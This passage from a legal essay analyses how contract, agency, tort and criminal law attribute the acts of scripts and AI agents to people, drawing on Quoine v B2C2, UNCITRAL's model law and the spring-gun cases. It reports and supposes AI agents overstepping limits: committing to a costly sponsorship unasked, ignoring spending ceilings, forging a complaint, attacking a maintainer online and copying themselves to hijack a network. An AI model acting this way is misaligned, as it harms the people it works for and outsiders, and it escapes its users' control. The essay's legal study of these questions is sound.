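At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 sent Quoine an email about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued, relying on a term on Quoine's website that made filled orders irreversible. It won at trial, and four of the five appeal judges agreed that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing the trades. But the price of bitcoin had risen so much that the trial judge thought it would be too harsh to make Quoine hand the bitcoin over, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages.

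### Whose knowledge counts, and when

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. Under Singapore law, there is no contract if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side knows it. If the other side merely ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

The defence requires someone to have known of the mistake, and nobody did when the trades were made at midnight. Quoine argued that if the parties had met on a trading floor just before the trades, B2C2 would have realised that anyone offering 10 bitcoin for an ether was making a mistake. The majority called this scenario wholly artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and hadn't bargained for a right to review the results, so the court wouldn't create one.

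The majority instead looked for a human decision behind the price, and asked what the programmer knew, because B2C2's software was deterministic. Such a program does only what its programmer has set it to do, so a court can work backwards from the output to the programmer's reasons for it. The programmer's knowledge is relevant from the programming until the contract is made. If that period ended earlier, someone could write an innocent program, learn that it was about to profit from another trader's mistake, and let it run. For the same reason, the majority also considered what the person running the program knew.

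The programmer must have known, or in equity ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and must have meant to take advantage of that. The legal scholars Low and Mik had objected that the trial judge's version of this test unrealistically credits the programmer with knowledge of a mistake that had not yet happened. The majority replied that the programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind. Fischer and Tognazzini give a similar answer about Jeff, who couldn't have foreseen the layoffs but could have foreseen treating people badly.

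Boonen passed the test. The trial judge had found that he set the deep price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. He knew that trades at that price were possible but thought them unlikely, and he learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards. The judge described his choice as opportunistic but not sinister.

The majority already had a simpler reason to reject the defence. In its view, the customers weren't mistaken about the price, because the two programs had arrived at it exactly as they were meant to. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, and a wrong assumption about the circumstances doesn't normally undo a contract. The majority applied the programmer test assuming that the customers had made the kind of mistake that could undo one, so a later court could probably depart from the test fairly easily.

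### Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Nothing in the wider market could explain the price, so such a trader would have seen at once that something had broken down. B2C2's email shows that it did see this. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he didn't think people who use them accept every result unconditionally. He would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity, under which a court can also protect anyone who has since bought the bitcoin in good faith.

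Mance pointed out that courts normally consider the state of the market when deciding whether someone must have noticed a mistake. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the market will realise the mistake. The majority's test leaves this out, because it mostly concerns what Boonen believed long before the trades. Quoine could have won only by showing that Boonen had foreseen that night's failure, or had believed that nobody would ever pay his price except by mistake. Almost any programmer with an honest reason for setting a fallback price would pass that test.

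This seems right to me as a description of how hard the defence becomes, but the majority's position has something going for it too.

 

Traders can agree in advance on when to cancel a trade. Quoine had posted a warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that it hadn't given users enough notice to make the warning part of the agreement. Mance replied that parties could have covered most mistakes in their contracts, and that the law of mistake exists for cases where they didn't.

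The majority's test is closer to one of authorship, because it depends on what somebody actually decided and why. Mance would have reversed the trades no matter who had set the price or why, as long as they plainly resulted from a breakdown.

### When a program sets its own terms

The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The purchasing agent shows why it may have to, because nobody chose the figure of 180 units, whereas Boonen did choose the number 10. A court tracing the agent's order back would find a language model, the manager's vague instruction and a notice about delays. It couldn't sensibly ask why the programmer had made the software order 180 units.

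A weaker form of the test might still work. Suppose the manager tells the agent to look for suppliers' pricing errors and buy before anyone notices. The manager is running the program and has the right type of mistake in mind, which should be enough to meet the weaker test even though the agent picks the supplier and the quantity.

The case is harder if the agent does this without being told to. Suppose a supplier's website lists the $55 part at 55 cents. The agent writes in its working notes that this is probably an error, and orders 10,000 units for $5,500. Nobody reads the notes until the next day. A human buyer who had the same thought could not enforce the contract, but under the majority's test no person knew of the mistake, so the supplier may have to deliver. Low and Mik had warned that requiring actual knowledge at the time of the contract could make people who trade by algorithm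 immune from the law of mistake. The programmer test avoids that problem for deterministic programs, but not for the agent. The case is easy under Mance's test, because any reasonable buyer would have spotted the error.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce assumed that a party to the contract, or someone acting for that party, programmed or operated the automated system. Kern (2026) notes that these texts didn't address autonomous actions by AI. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, also covers systems that outsiders build and run. It leaves most contract law as it is and adds a few rules.

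Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it or intervened in making it. The court can still refuse on other grounds, such as another law requiring a human to take part. UNCITRAL explains in the guide to enactment that it avoided the word "decision" in the article so as not to suggest that software has a will of its own.

Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions, either in a contract between them or by accepting a trading platform's rules. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this means the person with the strongest link to the action. A court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was and what is usual in the trade. The user doesn't have to know about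 the system's individual operations, and surprise at the outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other law, and the guide's account of an older rule helps to explain why. The attribution rule in UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce concerned whether a message really came from the person named as its sender. In some cases the recipient could rely on a message that an impostor had sent, so the rule effectively decided who bore the risk of forgery. Article 7 only links the output to a person rather than to the system, so that nobody can claim that the computer made the contract. National law determines whether that person can plead mistake, owes damages or has a claim against the software's provider.

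The drafters also considered a rule for determining a user's state of mind. One suggestion, similar to the programmer test in *Quoine*, was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. They dropped the idea because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much, and left the matter to judges. The Model Law therefore identifies the person behind an order but gives little guidance on how to determine what that person knew.

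**Article 8** is optional, because the drafters worried that it might interfere with national contract law. It starts from the principle that people who use an automated system bear the risk of what it produces. But unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side can't rely on an action if two conditions are met:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or ought to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

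This is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's. It doesn't require anyone to look back to a programmer's decision, so it can apply to an AI agent as easily as to a script. However, it isn't clear what a supplier ought to have known if the supplier was also using a program. The guide refers to a reasonable person in the same situation, but a court would still have to decide whether that person was watching the orders come in. In *Quoine*, the parties would have had much the same argument again, and B2C2 could have added that the irreversibility term was an agreement to the contrary.

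Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule or fails to perform a binding contract can't escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise.

A model law has no force until a state enacts it. The United Nations General Assembly recommended this one to all states in December 2024. The Commonwealth included automated contracting in its Model Law on Digital Trade in 2025. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, that model law comes with a substantial guide for states that want to fit it into their own legislation.

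### Electronic agents in American law

The United States has similar rules in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which the Uniform Law Commission published in 1999 and which is in force in every state except New York. Section 14 allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is any program or automated means that someone uses to act without human review, so both the buying script and the AI agent qualify.

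The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more limited. It bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. It leaves the test for attribution to other law. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any way, including from the context.

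The official comments to UETA treat an electronic agent as a tool and say that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. UETA's drafters foresaw that software might one day act autonomously rather than just automatically, and they expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. Neither statute has an equivalent of Article 8. UETA gives some relief to an individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, if there was no chance to correct it. People whose own software acts unexpectedly have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

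The word "agent" can mislead, because in law an agent is normally a person with authority to act for another. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, endorses the leading agency law scholar Deborah DeMott's view that an AI agent is an instrument a developer creates and a user deploys. It isn't the legal agent of either, however independently it runs.

An American appeals court recently reasoned similarly in a case outside contract law. Amazon had obtained a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. On the evidence so far, the judges decided that whoever instructs Comet is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer fraud statute. This provisional finding covers who accessed the website, but not who chose what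 to buy.

### European drafts

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect legislation based on the Model Law to take time. Their *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* offers clauses that two firms can put into their own contract without waiting for it. They prepared this working draft for the European Law Institute in a joint project with UNCITRAL, and the Institute hasn't yet approved it.

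In their draft, the parties agree not to challenge a contract merely because no human supervised the system. The firm that uses a system bears the legal effects of what it does, and there are four options for unexpected outcomes:

| Option | Does an unexpected outcome bind the user? |
| --- | --- |
| A | No |
| B | Yes, unless the user objects promptly and the other party agrees to release it |
| C | No, but the user must give prompt notice, and may choose to accept the outcome instead |
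| D | Only if the user fails to give prompt notice |

None of these options requires the other side to have known, or to have had reason to know, that the outcome was unexpected. All but B are therefore more favourable to the user than Article 8, and C could be very favourable. Under C, if the agent overspends on parts, the firm can keep them if their price then rises, or send notice that it doesn't wish to be bound if the price falls. The requirement of prompt notice limits this, but a supplier would still be wise to negotiate.

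A lot depends on what counts as unexpected, and the draft offers three definitions. The first covers actions outside the parameters or purposes in the contract, the second actions the parties couldn't reasonably have expected, and the third actions that deviate from the parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract. Under the third, what the manager wrote when configuring the agent largely determines which orders the firm can disown.

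According to Legal 500, the European Commission's draft Digital Fairness Act of November 2026 would require consumers to choose, when they first use a shopping agent, whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. A person would therefore make the final decision when someone else's interests may have influenced the purchase. Consumers would keep their usual rights even if they let the agent buy everything by itself.

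### The script and the surprising order

Under any of these rules, the manager's firm probably has to pay for the 800 units the script bought at $49. The script did what the manager had programmed it to do, and the supplier's side had no reason to think anyone was mistaken about a term. The manager was mistaken only about how the script's rule would work out over a day, which is not the kind of mistake that undoes a contract under *Quoine*. Article 7 attributes the orders to the script's user. Article 8 doesn't help the firm, because anyone who read the script could have expected it to keep buying while the price stayed below $50. Even if the supplier found eight identical orders in eight hours odd, that would satisfy only one of Article 8's two conditions.

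The firm is also bound by the agent's order for 180 units at $55, but for different reasons. There is no programmer's choice for the programmer test to examine, but the firm can be bound without one. To avoid the contract, the firm would have to show that the supplier knew of a mistake, and an order for 180 units at the supplier's own price doesn't suggest one. Under Article 7, the manager's surprise doesn't matter. Under Article 8, a manager who sets a ceiling of $10,000 can reasonably expect an order for $9,900, and in any case the supplier didn't know about the ceiling.

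The rules lead to different results only if the order is much stranger. Suppose the ceiling was merely part of the instructions, and the agent ignored it and ordered 18,000 units for $990,000 from a supplier that had sold the firm about a hundred a month for years. If the supplier's software accepted the order overnight, the majority in *Quoine* would probably hold the firm to it, since nobody had programmed that software to exploit such errors. Mance would probably let the firm out of the contract. Article 8 might too, if the court thought the supplier ought to have noticed. Under the draft European terms, the firm could escape through options A, C or D if the contract defined such an order as unexpected, whatever the supplier knew.

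### Authorship or risk

Contract law adapted to machines fairly easily because it never depended much on what people privately intended. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The judges said this belief wouldn't release him from the contract, even if the farmer knew of it, unless the farmer had promised old oats or knew the trainer thought he had promised them. Since a person can be bound to buy oats he didn't mean to buy, it isn't surprising that a firm can be bound to buy parts that nobody there decided to buy.

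The trades in *Quoine* show how little authorship matters to whether a party is bound. B2C2's price came from a number its own director had chosen, while Pulsar's purchases came from a program that Quoine had written and triggered without asking Pulsar. The majority held both to the same contracts, although B2C2 would have been much more firmly bound than Pulsar if authorship decided the question.

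Contract law does more than allocate risk in one respect. As with Ludwig's proxies, a rule that counts the agent's order as the firm's makes the firm the buyer, not just liable for someone else's purchase. But such a rule applies even if no one chose the quantity.

The programmer test is the main exception, because a court that applies it asks who made a decision and why. The court asks this only to find out whether someone exploited a mistake, though, and the test works best for scripts, where there is a decision to find. Elsewhere, the parties can largely settle attribution by agreement. The firm and its supplier could agree, for example, that orders for more than 150 units don't bind the firm unless a human confirms them. That agreement would change who had to pay for an order of 180 units without changing who had decided on it.

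## Agency, tort and criminal law: acting through another

A supplier can protect itself by contract, but people hurt by a machine usually have no agreement with its owner, so a court can't settle their case by asking what the parties accepted. Tort law, which compensates people for wrongs such as injury and fraud, and criminal law both have to connect the harm to somebody's conduct. Judges made this connection for people who acted through devices, and through other people, long before computers existed.

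### Devices set in advance

In 1825 Holbrook, who had lost tulips and roots worth at least £20 to thieves, set up a spring gun in his walled garden that would fire when somebody disturbed a wire. He posted no notice of it. According to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a summary for law students, a nineteen-year-old named Bird went in after an escaped peafowl, set off the gun and was severely wounded above the knee. Bird won in 1828. In *Bird v Holbrook*, the judge Burrough reasoned that Holbrook couldn't even have arrested Bird if Holbrook had been there, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly."

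The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that people had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it at an intruder's stomach, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot blew away much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court let the verdict stand.

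The Brineys were liable even though they were miles away when the gun went off and it wouldn't have gone off if Katko had stayed out. The court quoted the US Supreme Court's earlier statement that such an injury is no more justified than if the owner had "held the gun and fired it." It also relied on section 85 of the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. Under that section, landowners can't use a mechanical device to do what they couldn't lawfully do in person. Because the Brineys couldn't lawfully have shot Katko themselves for stealing jars, they couldn't lawfully set a gun to shoot him.

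The Restatement (Second) keeps this rule, but the person who set the gun escapes liability only if the intrusion would in fact have justified deadly force. An owner who is present and shoots a burglar reaching for a phone may have a defence if the phone reasonably looked like a pistol, but the owner of a spring gun can't claim such a mistake because nobody was watching the intruder when the gun fired.

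In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a criminal case about a trap gun, the Supreme Court of California explained that the rule's words "were he present" are a roundabout way of stating Burrough's principle and don't require a court to imagine the owner in the room. The court refused to allow even this limited defence in criminal law, because the setter's guilt would then depend on who happened to open the door. It also said that such devices are "without mercy or discretion", whereas an owner who was present might realise that deadly force wasn't necessary.

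Bohlen and Burns (1926) pointed out in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* that a spring gun can't tell a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose how much force to use or give a warning first. Even a watchdog recognises only the most frequent visitors. Barbed wire can't do any of these things either, but courts allow it because the injuries are slight and people generally know to expect it. Owners may therefore use a crude device as long as its mistakes do little harm.

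Justice Larson, who dissented in *Katko*, thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to shoot anyone. Both had testified that they only wanted to scare intruders away. If that was true, Larson would have held them liable only for negligence. His approach is closer to a test of authorship than the majority's, because it depends on what the couple meant to do. But it probably wouldn't have saved them, since they had moved the loaded gun from stomach height to leg height and so must have thought about where the shot would land. The Iowa Legislature's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) now avoids this problem by making it a crime to set a gun or trap that is meant for a person and can cause serious injury, even if nobody triggers it.

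A spring gun is a script with a single rule. When the Brineys set theirs in June, they decided what would happen to anyone who opened the door, but not who that would be or when. The spring-gun cases are therefore good authority for treating what a script does as its writer's own act.

These cases are weaker authority for configuring. Suppose the Brineys had told an AI security system to keep people out of the house, and it had locked Katko in the cellar for two days. The Brineys couldn't lawfully have done that themselves, so a court could still apply Burrough's principle. But the Supreme Court's opinion also described the owner as someone who "expected the trespasser and prepared an injury", and here the Brineys would have prepared only a guard. A system that could recognise a child or a firefighter, and shout a warning, would also avoid some of Bohlen and Burns's objections. As systems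 got better at this, installing one would become more acceptable, and it would be less obvious that the system's acts were the owner's.

### An unknowing person as the instrument

Criminal law treats some people as instruments of others. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unknowing person to carry out a crime commits that crime. If a poisoner hands a nurse a deadly dose, calling it medicine, and the nurse gives it to the patient, the poisoner, not the nurse, has committed murder.

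The plan doesn't even have to work as intended. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum (an opium solution) and told her to give the baby some as medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's murder conviction.

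The nurse in the first example is a free adult who means to give the patient a spoonful of liquid, and she may decide when to do it. Because she doesn't know what is in the bottle, the poisoning is still the poisoner's act. A go-between can have discretion, and even intentions, without becoming the author of the crime. If the purchasing agent turned out to have intentions of some kind, that alone wouldn't relieve the manager of responsibility.

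Some crimes can't be committed through another person, because their definition requires a particular person to perform the act. A man who falsely persuades a friend that her husband has died, so that she marries again, hasn't committed bigamy himself, because he hasn't married anyone. Fraud and theft don't have this restriction. A US federal statute punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if they had performed it directly, and its wording doesn't require a human go-between.

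Suppose the manager tells the purchasing agent to send the supplier a forged complaint about defective parts to get a discount. The manager has committed fraud, even if the agent wrote every word and chose which defect to invent. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that a presidential order of June 2026 directs federal prosecutors to prioritize AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to obtain data unlawfully. Those cases are similar because a person is using a new tool for a criminal purpose.

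If the agent forges the complaint without being told to, innocent agency doesn't help the prosecutor, because the doctrine requires a guilty person behind the innocent go-between. A prosecutor might argue that the manager was reckless, having known of a serious risk that the agent would cheat and ignored it. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, favour recklessness charges for harmful deployments, together with offences of endangering others. But fraud usually requires an intent to deceive, so recklessness would support only a lesser charge, if there is one. A manager convicted of reckless deployment would be guilty of switching on the agent, not of forging the complaint.

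### Consent, control and authority

Despite its name, innocent agency has little to do with the law of agency, which governs people who openly act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the standard American definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, under which a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. A poisoner who uses an unwitting nurse does not seek that consent.

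The rules on authority determine when an agent's dealings bind the principal. In the wording that Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces, there are two main kinds:

- **Actual authority.** The agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to act in this way.
- **Apparent authority.** A third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

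Suppose the firm employs a human buyer. The manager tells her to spend at most $10,000, and she orders parts for $12,000. She has no actual authority to do this, because she can't reasonably believe the manager wants it. But if the firm introduced her to the supplier as its buyer and never mentioned the limit, she has apparent authority, and the firm owes the supplier $12,000. The firm may be able to recover its loss from her.

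Apparent authority would apply easily to an AI agent, because it depends on what the firm did and what the supplier believed. Actual authority depends on what the agent believed, so a court would instead have to ask how a sensible human buyer would have understood the same instructions. The firm couldn't recover anything from the software, though it might have a claim against the company that sold it.

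Torts follow a different rule, respondeat superior. An employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it hired, trained and supervised them carefully. The employee is liable too. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, cites the Restatement for this point, which holds human agents responsible for their own torts even when they act within their authority. Employment is therefore the clearest example of liability without authorship, because the employer is liable for a tort that is the employee's act.

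The Restatement doesn't extend any of this to software. Under one of its comments, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, and programs are at present instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, the user is in the same legal position as if any other equipment had malfunctioned. The comment dates from 2006, and "at present" leaves room for change. However, a program that plans better than those of 2006 still can't consent to a legal relationship or pay damages.

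It is also unclear who the principal would be. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes how the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who adds instructions and tools, and the user all steer the same agent. Agency law normally requires an agent to be loyal to one principal unless everyone agrees otherwise. A human buyer who took orders from her employer, a software company and a web host would struggle to meet that requirement.

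The position paper tests one way around the problem, which is to treat the software as a subagent. Its example is LitAI, an imaginary literary agency whose software pitches an author's manuscript to hundreds of publishers. A subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's, and the software can do neither reliably. The paper concludes that LitAI is the author's agent and should take full responsibility for what its software does. This makes sense for a business that sells representation, but it is less convincing for the parts order, because a company that only rents out a language model hasn't agreed to buy anything on the firm's behalf.

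### A courier as tool, employee or contractor

Lawyers still draw analogies from agency law, and the choice of analogy can decide a case. Suppose the manager sends a delivery robot to collect the 180 parts and tells it only to be back by noon. The robot chooses a route through a crowded market and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist.

| | Robot as tool | Robot as employee | Robot as independent contractor |
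| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a court examines | How people made, sold and used the robot | Whether a human courier who drove like this would have been careless, and was on the firm's business | Whether the firm controlled how the contractor did the job |
| When the firm pays | If the manager was careless, for example by ignoring a warning about crowds | If the answer to both is yes, however careful the manager was | Normally never, unless the firm was itself at fault, for example in choosing the contractor |
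| Who else may have to pay | The manufacturer, if the robot was defective | The courier, if human | The contractor, if human |
| Whose wrong it is | The manager's or the manufacturer's | The courier's | The contractor's |

The last two columns assume a person in the robot's place. An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would have to decide whether a robot can drive carelessly. It could do this by comparing the robot with a careful human courier. The firm would then pay for every lapse below that standard, even when the firm itself was not at fault. That may be good policy, but it has little to do with what the manager decided.

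The contractor analogy leaves a worse gap, because a pedestrian injured by an independent courier has a claim against the courier rather than the firm. The courier may have money and insurance, but the robot has neither. It's also doubtful that the robot is much like a contractor. Under the Restatement, an employee is an agent whose principal controls, *or has the right to control*, the manner and means of the work. The manager let the robot choose its route but could have imposed one or stopped the robot at any moment, so under this test the robot looks more like an employee.

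Employers aren't liable for everything their employees do. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master is liable for an accident his servant causes on a detour while on the master's business, but not for one the servant causes while on "a frolic of his own". Similarly, under the Restatement, an act is outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

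A robot that goes around a closed street is on a detour. If it turns up in the wrong town, it isn't clearly on a frolic, because it had no personal reason to go there and may have misread the address. A test that depends on the employee's private purposes would rarely excuse the employer of a machine, unless courts found another way to decide what a machine's purposes are.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, starts from the work of Michael Bratman, a philosopher who understands intentions as parts of plans. A plan commits a person to a goal and rules out some later choices. When two people act together, their plans interlock, so each intends to reach the goal partly through what the other does and adjusts to the other along the way. Yao uses this theory to identify which facts a tort court should examine, such as who controlled the means, what the user authorised and where the system departed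 from its task. Yao doesn't claim that AI systems really share plans with their users.

The court would take the particular step that did the harm and put four questions to the log:

1. Had a human set an overall objective?
2. Do the subgoals and tool calls in the log show how the harmful step was meant to serve that objective?
3. Was the step within the system's declared scope and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by making a legal commitment or affecting an outsider?

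If the step was an unauthorised means to the user's objective, Yao applies the rules on contractors. If the system substituted an objective nobody had given it, Yao treats the step as a frolic, so the user is not liable and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. Yao's clearest example is a companion chatbot that drifts over many conversations into encouraging self-harm, though the user never asked for it. A high-risk boundary creates a duty to ask for confirmation, but doesn't by itself decide which rule applies. Where the person controls each step, Yao leaves the case to ordinary product law.

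One of Yao's cases closely resembles the parts order. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao classifies the sponsorship as a means to Heyneman's objective, not a frolic. But a request for meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure payment, so the developer or deployer may be liable if the agent had neither a spending cap nor a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given it blanket authority to make contracts, he would share the fault.

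The questions are harder to answer in another of Yao's cases. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after the project rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and blog about its work, and didn't review the post. Yao thinks the agent moved towards a frolic when it wrote the attack. But embarrassing a maintainer is also a way of getting code accepted, so the answer depends on whether the court describes the objective as getting fixes accepted or as helping the project. A better log wouldn't settle which description to use. The same difficulty arose with Jeff the rude manager, whose fault was foreseeable under one description but not under another.

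The contractor rule also gives people a reason not to control how the work is done. On Yao's account, a user who sets only the goal generally isn't liable for the means. A manager who chose the robot's streets would therefore be more likely to be liable than one who only set a noon deadline. This is tolerable between humans because the contractor can be sued and includes the cost of insurance in the price. Yao also says that the operator's liability in the coding case depends on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted. That seems sensible, but it treats leaving discretion to the machine as a reason for liability, which is the opposite of how the contractor rule treats it.

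### Filling the empty place

All these analogies have the same problem because the apparent wrongdoer is not a person. Legal scholars disagree about what should take the wrongdoer's place.

Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and then attribute that conduct to the system's human principals. They argue that judges already infer intent from behaviour and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, so legal intent has never been a description of anyone's inner life. They also tested whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures and whether they devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Under their approach, a supplier deceived by the agent's forged complaint could sue the firm for deceit without proving that any employee had lied.

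That seems fair in a civil case, because the firm received the discount, but it would be hard to defend convicting the manager on that basis. When courts attribute intent to a company, they can usually start with people inside it who knew or wanted something. With the unprompted forgery, there would be no such person, so attribution would create a guilty mind.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use the system's behaviour as evidence of what people did. They take its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the care somebody took. A graph of the people, companies and systems involved then helps a court trace fault among developers, deployers and users. In their example, a user makes a lawful request to "CreatorBot" for a report on market trends, and it launches a group of "ScraperBots" that copy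 huge amounts of copyrighted material. If the developer had built CreatorBot to gather whatever improved its reports, with no check on copyright, most of the fault would lie with the developer.

This preserves the difference between doing something and answering for it better than attribution does. But the first proxy has to be used carefully, because a system can move steadily towards a harmful goal that no human intended. The developer's own test results would be much better evidence of fault if they showed that earlier versions did the same. The graph is also hard to reconcile with Mukherjee and Chang's claim elsewhere that human and machine contributions are hopelessly entangled, since a court can trace fault only as far as it can separate those contributions.

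They also mention a much older solution, the Roman *peculium*, a fund that masters often gave a slave to manage. A master who had ordered a transaction owed the whole debt, but for other dealings connected with the fund, creditors could recover only up to its value. A similar rule would make the firm fully liable for orders the manager clicked, and liable up to a fixed sum for those the agent chose. This would match the distinction between deciding and configuring more closely than most modern rules do. However, suppliers would need to know the size of the fund, and a fund of $10,000 would do little to compensate an injured pedestrian.

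Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, is more interested in preventing harm than in assigning responsibility for it. Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what goes wrong when one party acts for another. The user knows less than the agent about what it is doing, has to leave it some discretion and can't be sure of its loyalty. If someone tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, for example, it's unclear which tactics are allowed, how often the agent should report back and whether it may bring in other agents. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will work well on systems that make many opaque decisions very quickly.

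Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for ways to prevent them in software. A human buyer can ignore a spending limit and take the consequences, but an AI agent has to place its order through an API, an interface that accepts requests from other programs, and the API can enforce the limit. They admit that developers have so far neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and want developers to cover both in training.

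Their argument works well for limits that a programmer can state exactly, but less well for the forged complaint, which the agent would send through the same email tool as an honest one. Kolt's doubts are stronger there because somebody would have to notice that the complaint was false.

Before anyone can be held liable or punished, someone has to find out who was behind the agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who taps "yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one chose that route.

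Arbel and colleagues want the law to connect every action by an AI to a human principal, much as banks have to know who their customers are. This "thin" identity would give the FBI a name, but the person named agreed only to a faster connection. Arbel and colleagues don't think it is enough either, because agents will make many decisions that no human reviews. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property and be sued, and an act would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The human owners could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

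An A-corp would supply the contractor missing from the injured pedestrian's case, with assets to pay for the wrist. Arbel and colleagues also expect it to make the AI systems behave better. *Agents Aren't Agents* denies that liability can discipline a model directly, because a model doesn't fear losing money or its reputation. Arbel and colleagues reply, in effect, that fear isn't necessary, because an agent with goals needs money and computing power to reach them and so has a reason to avoid fines. This depends on the systems in charge having fairly stable goals, which Arbel and colleagues expect competition among A-corps to produce over time. The case for A-corps as a source of compensation for victims is much less speculative.

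### California's bar on blaming the machine

Defendants have already tried to shift responsibility to the machine itself. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada's website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

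California law now bars the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The text is in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

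The statute doesn't make anyone liable. The pedestrian would still have to prove that the manager was careless or the robot was defective. The statute also preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The California Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to make this clearer. The robot's manufacturer couldn't argue that the robot chose the market by itself, but could argue that the manager had ignored a warning about crowds.

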